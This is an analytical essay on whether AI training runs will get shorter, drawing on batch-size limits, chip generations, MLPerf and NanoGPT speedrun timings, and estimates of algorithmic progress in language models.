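Suppose the batch starts at a tenth of the critical size, and the developer quadruples both the chips and the batch. The number of adjustments falls from 11 times the minimum to 3.5 times, so training time falls to 32 per cent of its original length rather than 25 per cent. The run also needs 27 per cent more text, and therefore 27 per cent more compute, to reach the same loss. If the batch is already at the critical size, the same quadrupling cuts training time only to 63 per cent and uses two and a half times the compute. In that case, no number of extra chips could cut training time below half its original length if each adjustment still takes the same time.

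The critical batch size tends to rise as a model improves, which is one reason developers enlarge the batch during training. Meta raised Llama's batch size from 4 million tokens to 16 million. Developers can also divide the model among more chips, so that each adjustment takes less time. Faster chips avoid most of the difficulty because they process the same batch sooner. Batch size therefore constrains growth in chip numbers more than growth in chip speed. A cluster with four times the peak speed may cut a run to somewhat more than a quarter of its length, in which case a developer would need some software improvement to reach the test's threshold.

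### What the four-nanometre condition excludes

The test rules out any "node shrink below four nanometres", which excludes only one way of making a chip faster, using smaller transistors. A developer could still change number formats and double the number of chips, which would take eighteen months at the trend rate.

Chip designers can also make chips faster without shrinking transistors. Nvidia made Blackwell faster than Hopper on nearly the same process by joining two large pieces of silicon in each package and making them work as one chip. It rates the B200, an early Blackwell chip, at about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, 2.3 times as many as an H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Blackwell had largely displaced Hopper in Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025. Developers keep using their old clusters when a new chip comes out, so some baseline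 runs from around that time must still have used Hopper chips. Replacing an H100 cluster with twice as many B200s would give a developer 4.6 times the speed. At the same utilisation, and with no change in the training method, the Llama run would take 14 days instead of 66.

Three-nanometre chips in systems other than Nvidia's Vera Rubin could also void the bet. Amazon described Trainium3, which it released in December 2025, as its first three-nanometre AI chip. Outside reports generally put Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, at three nanometres too. Ironwood matters because Google trains its own models on TPUs, and SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to over a million Ironwood chips, mainly for training. Microsoft's Maia 200 also uses a three-nanometre process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon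 Strategies*. Microsoft designed it to run finished models, but a developer could use such a chip to generate the answers in reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether the condition would then apply.

Nvidia's new Rubin chips may arrive too late to dominate the training runs of mid-2027. Shipments had begun by autumn 2026, but Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July. Developers usually need some months to install a new system and get it working reliably. Google's and Amazon's chips have had more time to be deployed, so Google or Anthropic is more likely to void the bet than a developer that depends on Nvidia.

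The phrase "without a node shrink" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the 2027 run must not use chips below four nanometres, or that the process must not have shrunk between the two runs. If a developer used three-nanometre chips for both runs, the condition would fail on the first reading but hold on the second. On either reading, the condition would not show whether the 2027 cluster was faster, which is what it was supposed to control for.

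### Developers choose how long to train

The calculations so far assume that a developer uses better hardware to finish the same run sooner. In practice, developers have mostly used it to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Clusters haven't grown that fast, and longer runs have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year across all notable models since 2010. It estimates a factor of 1.4 for frontier language models since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. At these rates, a 90-day run would grow to 118 or 149 days in eighteen months.

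However, most of the increase seems to have come before 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 15 days and GPT-4 in 95. Since then, the published lengths of the largest runs have hardly changed. The following are all the runs above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's table of training times.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
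| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days. At the speed of the Grok 3 run, xAI's cluster could have completed a run of GPT-4's size in under six days. Six models are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that developers settle on about three months and then train the largest model their cluster can manage in that time.

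This is why the test can fail while software improves quickly. If a developer's cluster becomes four times as fast and its training method twice as efficient, another 90-day run takes just as long as the last one but produces a model that would previously have needed eight times the compute. A run equal to the old one is now a medium-sized job, for which the developer may reserve only a small part of the cluster. LG's EXAONE 4.0, published in July 2025, took 133 days for 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, although ByteDance had already done a larger run in 21 days. LG's methods were hardly six times worse, so it most likely had fewer chips to spare.

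Epoch AI has argued that there is a maximum useful length. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must release a model on a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it has longer to train but must commit to older chips and older methods. Let g be the rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve, and let L be the length of the run in years. The final result is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

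which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Together these make a factor of 4.05, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer that trained for longer would have got a better model by starting later. With allowance for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months. It estimated that frontier runs, if they kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, would reach the limit in about May 2027, almost exactly when the test's later runs are due.

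The argument holds for a developer in that position, but past runs suggest that few developers are in it. In 95 runs with known length and chips, the chip model was on average two and a half years old, so developers weren't timing their runs to catch the newest hardware. Shorter runs also didn't tend to use better chips, which they should have if developers had waited to buy them. New generations of chips come out only every year or two, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A company can also use its chips for something else after the run, which makes buying early less costly than in the model. Competition probably matters more, since a rival may release a better model during a nine-month run. The argument works better as a rough ceiling on training time than as an account of how developers decide, and every run in the table is less than half that long.

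Software acceleration would lower the maximum useful length of a training run, because a developer loses more by committing to an old method when methods improve faster. But this effect is too weak to support the test. If algorithmic progress rose from threefold to tenfold a year, the maximum would fall from 8.6 months to 4.6, and developers could still train for three months. The maximum would fall to a quarter of its original length only if algorithms improved about 200-fold a year.

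Very few developers now publish the training times needed for the test. Epoch AI's table has three from 2025, for Grok 3, EXAONE 4.0, and FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model that took three days to train. Only Grok 3 was a frontier language model, and it came out almost a year before the test's baseline. The table has no training time for Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or for any model from 2026. Even published times can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists 89 days for Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta's count of chip-hours implies 78 days if all 16,384 chips were running throughout.

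## Timed benchmarks with a fixed training task

Frontier developers seldom publish training times, but engineers in two public benchmarks repeatedly train the same model to the same standard and report how long it took. In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, entrants train a fixed model on hardware of their choice. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open online competition in which entrants can change the training method but must all use the same hardware.

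In the training-time equation, T = C0 / (A × N × F × U), MLPerf keeps algorithmic efficiency A nearly constant while the number of chips N, their speed F and their utilisation U vary. The speedrun keeps N constant and F nearly constant, and almost all the change in T comes from A.

### What MLPerf times

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes training benchmark results about twice a year. According to its *MLPerf Training*, each benchmark consists of a dataset and a quality target, and the score is the elapsed time an entrant needs to reach that target. Training times vary by chance, so entrants repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. Language-model results are still uncertain by about 5 per cent. In the closed division, entrants must all use the reference model, so they compete on hardware and code. The open division allows a different model or training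 method.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the target is a log perplexity of 5.6 on C4, a collection of web text. Log perplexity is the loss per token, and a value of 5.6 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if about 270 candidates were equally likely. That is a poor score for a model of this size, and entrants reach it after a tiny fraction of the training Meta gave the original.

The benchmark's share of Meta's full training run can be estimated from entries that used the same chips as Meta, Nvidia's H100s. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took part in a run that lasted 27.33 minutes on 2,496 Blackwell chips, and says it was 2.1 times as fast as an Nvidia entry on 2,560 H100s. The H100 entry must therefore have taken about 57 minutes, or 2,450 chip-hours. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, about 12,600 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the entrants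 may have used faster number formats than Meta did. But even if they got twice as much computation from each chip, the benchmark covers less than 0.02 per cent of the full run. On the same assumptions, the 8,192-chip system that set the current record of about seven minutes would need one to two months for Meta's whole run.

MLCommons (2026) openly calls the task for one of its newer benchmarks, GPT-OSS 20B, "a representative sliver of end-to-end training", chosen to keep costs down. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, a German trade report, also notes that entrants only partly train each language model. But Nvidia ends its account of the same round by claiming that companies can compress months-long training cycles into minutes or hours, which nobody in MLPerf has done.

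The shortness of the task matters less when comparing one round with another, since everyone trains the same sliver.

### Where the Llama 3.1 405B record came from

Blackwell chips set the record for this benchmark in three successive rounds. CoreWeave (2025) announced the June 2025 result jointly with Nvidia and IBM. Nvidia improved on it in November 2025 with 5,120 chips and also entered a cluster half that size. According to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, Microsoft Azure set the June 2026 record. CoreWeave writes in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* that it entered the same round with Blackwell Ultra, a faster version of the chip.

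| Round | Entrant | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0, June 2025 | CoreWeave, Nvidia, IBM | 2,496 Blackwell | 27.33 | 1,137 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | Nvidia | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.79 | 802 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | Nvidia | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 853 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | Microsoft Azure | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 | 965 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | CoreWeave | 4,096 Blackwell Ultra | 9.77 | 667 |

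Between June 2025 and June 2026 the record fell from 27.33 minutes to 7.07, a speed-up of 3.87. The number of chips grew 3.28-fold over the same period. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a factor of 1.18 for useful speed per chip:

27.33 / 7.07 = 3.87 = (8,192 / 2,496) × 1.18

The extra chips account for 88 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. If each result could be off by 5 per cent, speed per chip could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.07 to 1.30.

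So training time for a fixed task fell very nearly as much as *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* specifies, in twelve months rather than eighteen. The fall happened on one generation of chips, under rules that left almost no room for a better algorithm.

The factor of 1.18 understates the improvement in software, however, because larger clusters waste more of each chip's time. Nvidia's smaller entry from November 2025 makes it possible to separate the two effects. It used nearly the same number of chips as the June 2025 entry, and by Nvidia's calculation each chip was 42 per cent faster. From there to Azure's record, the number of chips grew 3.2-fold but the speed only 2.66-fold, a loss of 17 per cent. The full decomposition is then

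3.87 = 3.28 (more chips) × 1.42 (faster code and number format) × 0.83 (loss at larger scale)

Assuming the same scaling loss, 8,192 chips running the June 2025 code would have taken about ten minutes. The original 2,496 chips running the November 2025 code would have taken about nineteen. Even when the scaling loss is counted against the extra chips, they account for about three quarters of the speed-up.

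Much of the 42 per cent came from a switch to 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia used it in all its language-model entries that November, returning to 8 bits for the last few steps to protect accuracy. Blackwell's peak speed in 4 bits is twice its peak in 8, so the chips achieved a smaller share of their peak speed than before. This is typical of a new format and leaves engineers room for later improvement.

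The factor of 0.83 is the least certain of the three, because the entrants changed from round to round. It combines the efficiency lost by using a bigger cluster with the effects of differences between Azure's and Nvidia's networks and settings, and with any software gains between November and June. If the code improved in those seven months, the true scaling loss was more than 17 per cent.

A baseline on older chips would have made the fall in training time much steeper. The drop from the H100 entry's 57 minutes to Azure's seven is a factor of eight, with just over three times as many chips. Even that comparison would meet the hinge test's condition on node shrinks.

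### Settings that suit a sliver

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server maker, cut its time on the same benchmark almost tenfold without changing the hardware. It entered a single rack of Blackwell Ultra chips in the open division of v6.0. The company told MLCommons that it started at 475 minutes and reached 158 by shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the developer keeps adjustments to the model small. It then used smaller batches to reach 50 minutes.

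A rack holds 72 of these chips, so HPE's best run took at most 60 chip-hours, against 965 for Azure's record. If both met the same quality target, Azure used about sixteen times as much chip time to finish seven times sooner. This is probably due to the trade-off over batch size, since thousands of chips need large batches to stay busy.

The benchmark run covers less than a five-thousandth of the full training run, so a warm-up takes up a large part of the benchmark but almost none of the full run. HPE's result therefore does not mean that a full run could be ten times shorter. Someone who saw only the two times, 475 minutes and 50, could easily mistake the difference for a breakthrough in algorithms.

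### Faster code on the same chips

The Llama 3.1 405B series ended with v6.0. The next round, v6.1, came out on 16 November 2026, and Nvidia (2026) does not include the 405B model among the seven benchmarks it lists for that round. The largest pre-training task is now DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Entrants have timed it in two rounds.

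In June 2026 CoreWeave trained the model to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 Blackwell Ultra chips. Five months later, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, training took 1.53 minutes on the same number and type of chips. This 1.32-fold speedup is about as close as MLPerf comes to measuring a systems gain alone, though differences in networking or between entrants could account for some of it. Hardwareluxx puts the gains from software tuning in this round at 20 to 85 per cent on Nvidia's chips, depending on the model, and at about 20 per cent on AMD's. It also mentions that coding agents now help to tune the low-level code, but doesn't estimate their contribution.

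Nvidia makes a similar claim for the months before June, saying that its engineers raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell Ultra from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip in three months, a factor of 1.27, without changing the chip. Nvidia obtained this figure with its own software and presents it separately from its MLPerf results. The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Nvidia also gives a speed of 6,338 tokens a second per chip, or about 260 billion operations per token. Six times the 37 billion active parameters is 222 billion, and the attention calculations, which that formula leaves out, could plausibly account for the rest.

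The gain seems to have come from many small repairs. Nvidia describes six changes and gives overall figures for five of them, counting the first two together:

- Letting the chips carry out a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the ordinary processor, and merging small operations, added more than 8 per cent.
- Streamlining the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts added 5 per cent.
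- Exchanging data between chips while they were still calculating added 8 per cent.
- Dividing the model more evenly, so that no group of chips had to wait for another, added 4 per cent.

Together, these multiply to 1.27. The exact match is partly luck, since Nvidia also moved the attention calculations to 8 bits and gives no overall figure for that change.

If the peak speed is about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, the improvement raised utilisation from 26 to 33 per cent. If utilisation kept growing by the same factor every three months, it would pass 100 per cent after about fourteen months. Such gains are probably largest when a benchmark, chip or number format is new, because engineers have not yet fixed the obvious problems. DeepSeek-V3 joined MLPerf in June 2026, so both its gains come from this early period.

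The later round also contains the clearest example of the objection to the hinge test. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, describes two training runs of DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system, one with 256 chips and one with 1,024. Using four times as many chips cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, within a single round of results and on the same type of machine.

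Such nearly perfect scaling does not continue at larger chip counts. CoreWeave describes its v6.0 scaling from 2,048 to 8,192 chips as near-linear, but quadrupling the chips made training only 2.7 times as fast, cutting the time from 5.54 minutes to 2.02.

Changing the chip can matter as much as adding more. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 Blackwell Ultra chips. On the other benchmarks in Nvidia's comparison, Vera Rubin was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A smaller manufacturing process does not guarantee a speedup. Google needed 1.70 minutes on 8,192 Ironwood chips, which are made on a three-nanometre process according to outside reports. The same number of four-nanometre Blackwell Ultra chips took 1.53 minutes.

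MLPerf v6.1 added the suite's first benchmark for reinforcement learning on a large language model, using a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. Hardwareluxx found that extra chips helped much less on this benchmark than on DeepSeek-V3, and suspects that the work is harder to divide or requires too much communication. If frontier reinforcement learning has the same problem, larger clusters will shorten it less than they shorten ordinary training. The benchmark has appeared in only one round so far, so there is no trend yet to separate into software and hardware gains.

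### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun began in 2024 with llm.c, a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That version has about 124 million parameters. On a machine with eight H100s, training took 45 minutes to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, turned the result into a race to reach the same loss on the same kind of machine in less time. Contributors may change the architecture and the training procedure, and every record comes with its code and training curves.

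They got below three minutes by January 2025. By 2026 they had cut the time to roughly a minute and a half, about a thirtieth of the original.

Most records beat the previous one by a modest amount. Changes to the model's architecture contributed most overall. Contributors replaced the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies between its large multiplications, and added skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. Another important change was a new optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the rule for turning the model's errors into adjustments of its parameters.

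Because the hardware is fixed, estimating how many operations each record run performed makes it possible to separate algorithmic progress from systems gains. The number of operations fell almost as fast as the elapsed time, so nearly all the saving was algorithmic. Everything else, including better utilisation and faster number formats, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. These estimates are approximate because they rely on AI models' readings of the competition's logs. On the speedrun's medium track, which starts from a model with 350 million parameters, the gap between the reductions in operations and elapsed time is somewhat larger.

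This is almost the reverse of MLPerf, where the rules exclude most algorithmic progress and engineers still find systems gains of 30 or 40 per cent between rounds. One reason the systems gain is so small here is that llm.c was already highly optimised. Another is that eight chips in one box exchange data quickly and rarely sit idle, whereas much of Nvidia's work on DeepSeek-V3 went into problems that arise when thousands of chips must work together. The factor of 1.1 is therefore a poor guide to how much training time better code could save on a frontier run.

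Systems gains may also have been larger before the speedrun began. Training GPT-2 XL, the biggest GPT-2 model, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. By then computing power was about ten times cheaper, and his run needed about a third of the operations. Better use of the chips would explain the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5. But the prices and the amount of training in 2019 are so uncertain that the true factor could be close to one, or several times larger.

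### How far the speedrun's progress carries over

The early records fell quickly largely because contributors started from a 2019 design and could immediately apply five years of published improvements that llm.c had left out to stay faithful to GPT-2. A thirtyfold gain in about two years is more than fivefold a year, which would look like dramatic acceleration compared with the usual estimates. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, it comes to about 1.6-fold a year, the rate cited in the hinge-questions post for algorithmic progress in general.

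The lower figure leaves out improvements in data, since everyone trains on the same text. Including them might raise the total from thirtyfold to about three hundredfold, or 2.2-fold a year. That estimate is much less certain because it depends on details of GPT-2's training that OpenAI never fully described. Some of the apparent improvement in data may only reflect that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times.

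The competition's small scale is a more serious limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, eight H100s do about 3 × 10^17 operations in a minute and a half. GPT-4's training took about 70 million times as many. Some methods save more as models grow and others stop working, so a ranking of ideas at this size may not hold for frontier models. The available checks are mildly encouraging. The improvements gave similar savings on the medium track, and only slightly smaller ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but Jordan has warned that some of the other innovations are unlikely to scale.

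Contributors also all aim for the same target, a loss of 3.28 on one dataset. Thousands of attempts will turn up learning rates and schedules that happen to suit that target but would be useless for a longer run, much as HPE's settings suited its small part of Llama training. As the record approaches a minute, it also depends more on overheads such as loading data and preparing the code to run, which hardly affect a three-month training run. Counting operations or tokens would be a better measure of progress from here on.

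A record time doesn't measure the effort behind it. If twice as many people enter, or if they bring AI agents that try ideas overnight, the record will fall faster even if each hour of research yields no more than before. To use the speedrun as evidence of acceleration, someone would have to track how many people and agents took part and how many experiments they ran.

The experiments are also cheap. A record attempt uses about a fifth of a chip-hour, which costs around 55 cents at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported. Contributors to the speedrun can test a thousand ideas for about $550, so even very fast progress there would not weaken Ege Erdil's argument about experiment compute.

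### A GPT-4-level model in a minute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a leading lab would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute in 2027. His prediction is quoted in a Manifold prediction market, *Before 2028, will anyone train a GPT-4-level model in a minute?*, where traders in spring 2025 put the chance at 14 per cent. One commenter pointed to MLPerf, where about 11,000 H100s had trained GPT-3 to a certain threshold in four minutes. The commenter was unsure how that threshold compared with GPT-3's real training but thought training was "getting fast".

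The comparison is badly misleading because it makes the forecast look nearly fulfilled. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit precision, 11,000 H100s do about 10^21 operations in four minutes. GPT-3's full training took roughly 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so the cluster would have needed about 20 hours to train the whole model. A run of GPT-4's size, 2.1 × 10^25 operations, would have taken eight weeks.

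Completing a single training run in one minute is close to impossible, however many chips a developer has, because training is partly sequential. Llama 3.1 405B took about a million weight updates, one after another. To fit them into a minute, the cluster would have to finish each one in 60 millionths of a second instead of nearly six seconds. Under the market's rules, training 1,440 such models in a day also counts, so the forecast is about total computing power.

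In that form it is less far-fetched. The site in Cedar Rapids should have the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s in November 2027, enough for about 8 × 10^22 16-bit operations a minute at 40 per cent utilisation. Training GPT-4 took about 250 times as many operations. Matching it with one minute of training would therefore require methods 250 times as efficient as GPT-4's, and a developer would have to use the whole site for the demonstration. Compared with GPT-4's 95 days, training time per model would fall by a factor of about 137,000, which is roughly a factor of 540 from more and faster chips multiplied by a factor of 250 from better methods.

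Whether methods can improve that much in time depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If they improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, a 250-fold gain takes five years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that is a few months after the market's deadline. At 1.6-fold a year, the same gain takes almost twelve years.

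## Estimating algorithmic progress from runs of equal compute

The rate of algorithmic progress determines whether a 250-fold gain in efficiency takes five years or twelve, but training times are a poor guide to that rate. When two runs use equal compute, a better method still produces a better model. An analyst can therefore ignore training times and measure how much better the later model is.

### From a lead in points to a compute multiplier

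Suppose an earlier and a later run used the same training compute C, and both models took the same tests. Let d be the later model's lead in points. To express this lead as a saving in compute, the analyst needs to know s, the number of points that the earlier developer would have gained from ten times as much compute, with the same data and methods.

On a suitable scale, capability rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so the old and new methods follow parallel lines:

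old score = b + s × log10(C)

new score = b + d + s × log10(C)

Let C′ be the compute with which the old method would match the new model. Setting the old score at C′ equal to the new score at C gives s × log10(C′ / C) = d, and therefore

C′ / C = 10^(d/s)

This ratio is the compute multiplier. If the two runs are t years apart, the multiplier per year is

10^(d / (s × t))

For example, suppose that tenfold compute raises the score by 10 points and that the later model, trained eighteen months after the earlier one, scores 6 points higher. The old method would have needed 10^0.6, or about 4, times as much compute to match it. That is a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, per year.

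The formula measures only algorithmic progress. It doesn't include the number of chips, their speed or their utilisation, so a developer who quadruples its cluster gets the same result as before. It also excludes systems gains such as FlashAttention, which reorganises the attention calculation to shorten training but leaves the number of operations in C unchanged.

The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to s, which is in the exponent. If tenfold compute added 5 points instead of 10, the same lead would imply 6.3-fold progress a year, and if it added 15, only 1.8-fold. The safest way to estimate s is from a family of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same data and methods. A line fitted to models of all dates will usually be too steep, because newer models tend to be both larger and better made, so the slope includes gains that didn't come from compute.

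### GPT-3 and its successor of equal size

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho used other GPT models to see how MMLU scores rise with compute, and concluded that the two models imply algorithmic progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over slightly more than five years, this comes to a factor of roughly 40 to 4,000, so OpenAI would have needed about 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP to reach the same score with its 2020 methods. The lower figure is about half of what GPT-4 took, and the higher one is about twice the largest run known to Epoch AI.

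The two models differ in more than their training methods. Gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-3 was not trained to do, and MMLU had been public for almost five years when gpt-oss-20b came out. Percentage scores are also an unsuitable scale, because they flatten out near 100.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a better scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 50 per cent where the two are equal. They then chose the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduced the real scores. This step doesn't use dates or compute, so the scale doesn't presuppose any rate of progress. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has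 2.65.

To find s, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so tenfold compute is worth 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.387. They then looked at the models that led in capability when they came out, leaving out those they knew to be distilled. In this group, the part of capability that compute could not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The formula gives

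10^(0.297 / 0.387) ≈ 5.9

or about 6-fold a year.

A rough check supports this. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. If better methods and data contributed 0.30, the other 0.25 would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI found for frontier language models. If compute had not grown, progress of 0.30 a year would have taken three and a half years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, instead of two years and five months.

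But the three families give different values of s. Ho and colleagues get 4-fold progress a year using the LLaMA 2 family alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone. They could not explain why extra compute seemed to help Llama 3.1 so much less. Drawing one line through all models is also risky, because in their results that line is steeper (0.22 instead of 0.168) and cuts the estimate from 6-fold to 2.7-fold.

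### The same capability with less compute

An analyst can also hold capability constant and look for later models that reach it with less compute. If the old model took C1 and the new one C2, the annual multiplier is

(C1 / C2)^(1/t)

If a model matches a two-year-old predecessor with a ninth of the compute, that implies threefold algorithmic progress a year. This method doesn't use s, but it needs models of equal capability. Exact matches are rare, so analysts accept any model whose capability falls within some band.

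Ho and colleagues tried this with bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they fitted a line through the first model with known compute and each later model that set a new record for using less. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Small changes to the bands made a big difference, as the estimate was 300-fold a year for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 but 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7.

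One reason may be the width of the bands. Tenfold compute corresponds to 0.387 units, so 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute. A later model at the bottom of a band can therefore look six times as efficient as a first model at the top, even if the method hasn't changed. Selecting models for low compute makes this error more likely. It also favours models with underestimated compute, and even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of three.

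Ho and colleagues also compared models at equal compute, using models within a factor of 1.4 of a given amount. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. With the same s, the median converts to 10.8-fold a year, close to the 10-fold from the comparison in the other direction. But the converted values range from 1.8-fold to more than 13,000-fold a year, so the agreement may be partly luck. Ho and colleagues trust these direct comparisons less than their main estimate of 6-fold.

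### How fast compute requirements have fallen

In the earliest well-known estimate, from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI looked for the least compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 that minimum had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The standard reference for language models has been a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted an equation for loss to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, with terms for model size, amount of data and date, and their central estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker reached the same central estimate with a different statistical model.

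Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly 60-fold. The estimate for one level was 30,000-fold. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier work, is 20-fold a year.

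| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Least compute to match AlexNet | 1.7-fold | not given here |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical fit, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale, with s from Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute at fixed capability | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, overall view) |
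| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Similar estimates don't necessarily confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, and argues that they describe different things. Two concern training efficiency, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which falls mostly because of distillation.

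Scher's numbers are higher partly because he measured catch-up, the rate at which developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. A developer catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, copy published methods, and know from the start that the goal is possible. The leading developer has none of these advantages, so progress at the frontier, or how fast the best model would improve without more compute, could be considerably slower than catch-up.

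If "equally large" in the training-time test means equally capable, the relevant rate is catch-up. For training time to fall to one quarter in eighteen months on an unchanged cluster, the compute needed must then fall 2.5-fold a year. Every central estimate for language models in the table is above that, so a developer could pass the test with the same cluster and methods improving no faster than before.

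In his post for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and describes his 10-fold estimate as a personal best guess. He still thinks several-fold progress per year is likely, because different methods and individual examples all suggest it. That seems right, but these data can't distinguish a 3-fold rate from a 10-fold one.

### Better data and borrowed compute

At 10-fold a year, methods would have improved nearly a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved this much, because the two models have similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data. Beren Millidge had made the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing to the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic text written by other models. Millidge thought that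 algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, and gave reinforcement learning as an example. But he added that reinforcement learning became workable partly because better data had produced models that could succeed at some tasks from the start.

Algorithmic progress, as usually defined, includes better data, so better data doesn't bias the estimate of total progress. The estimate is misleading only if read as a measure of new ideas about training. A researcher can separate the effects of data and training ideas by training old methods on new data and new methods on old data.

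Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this with one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models with the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

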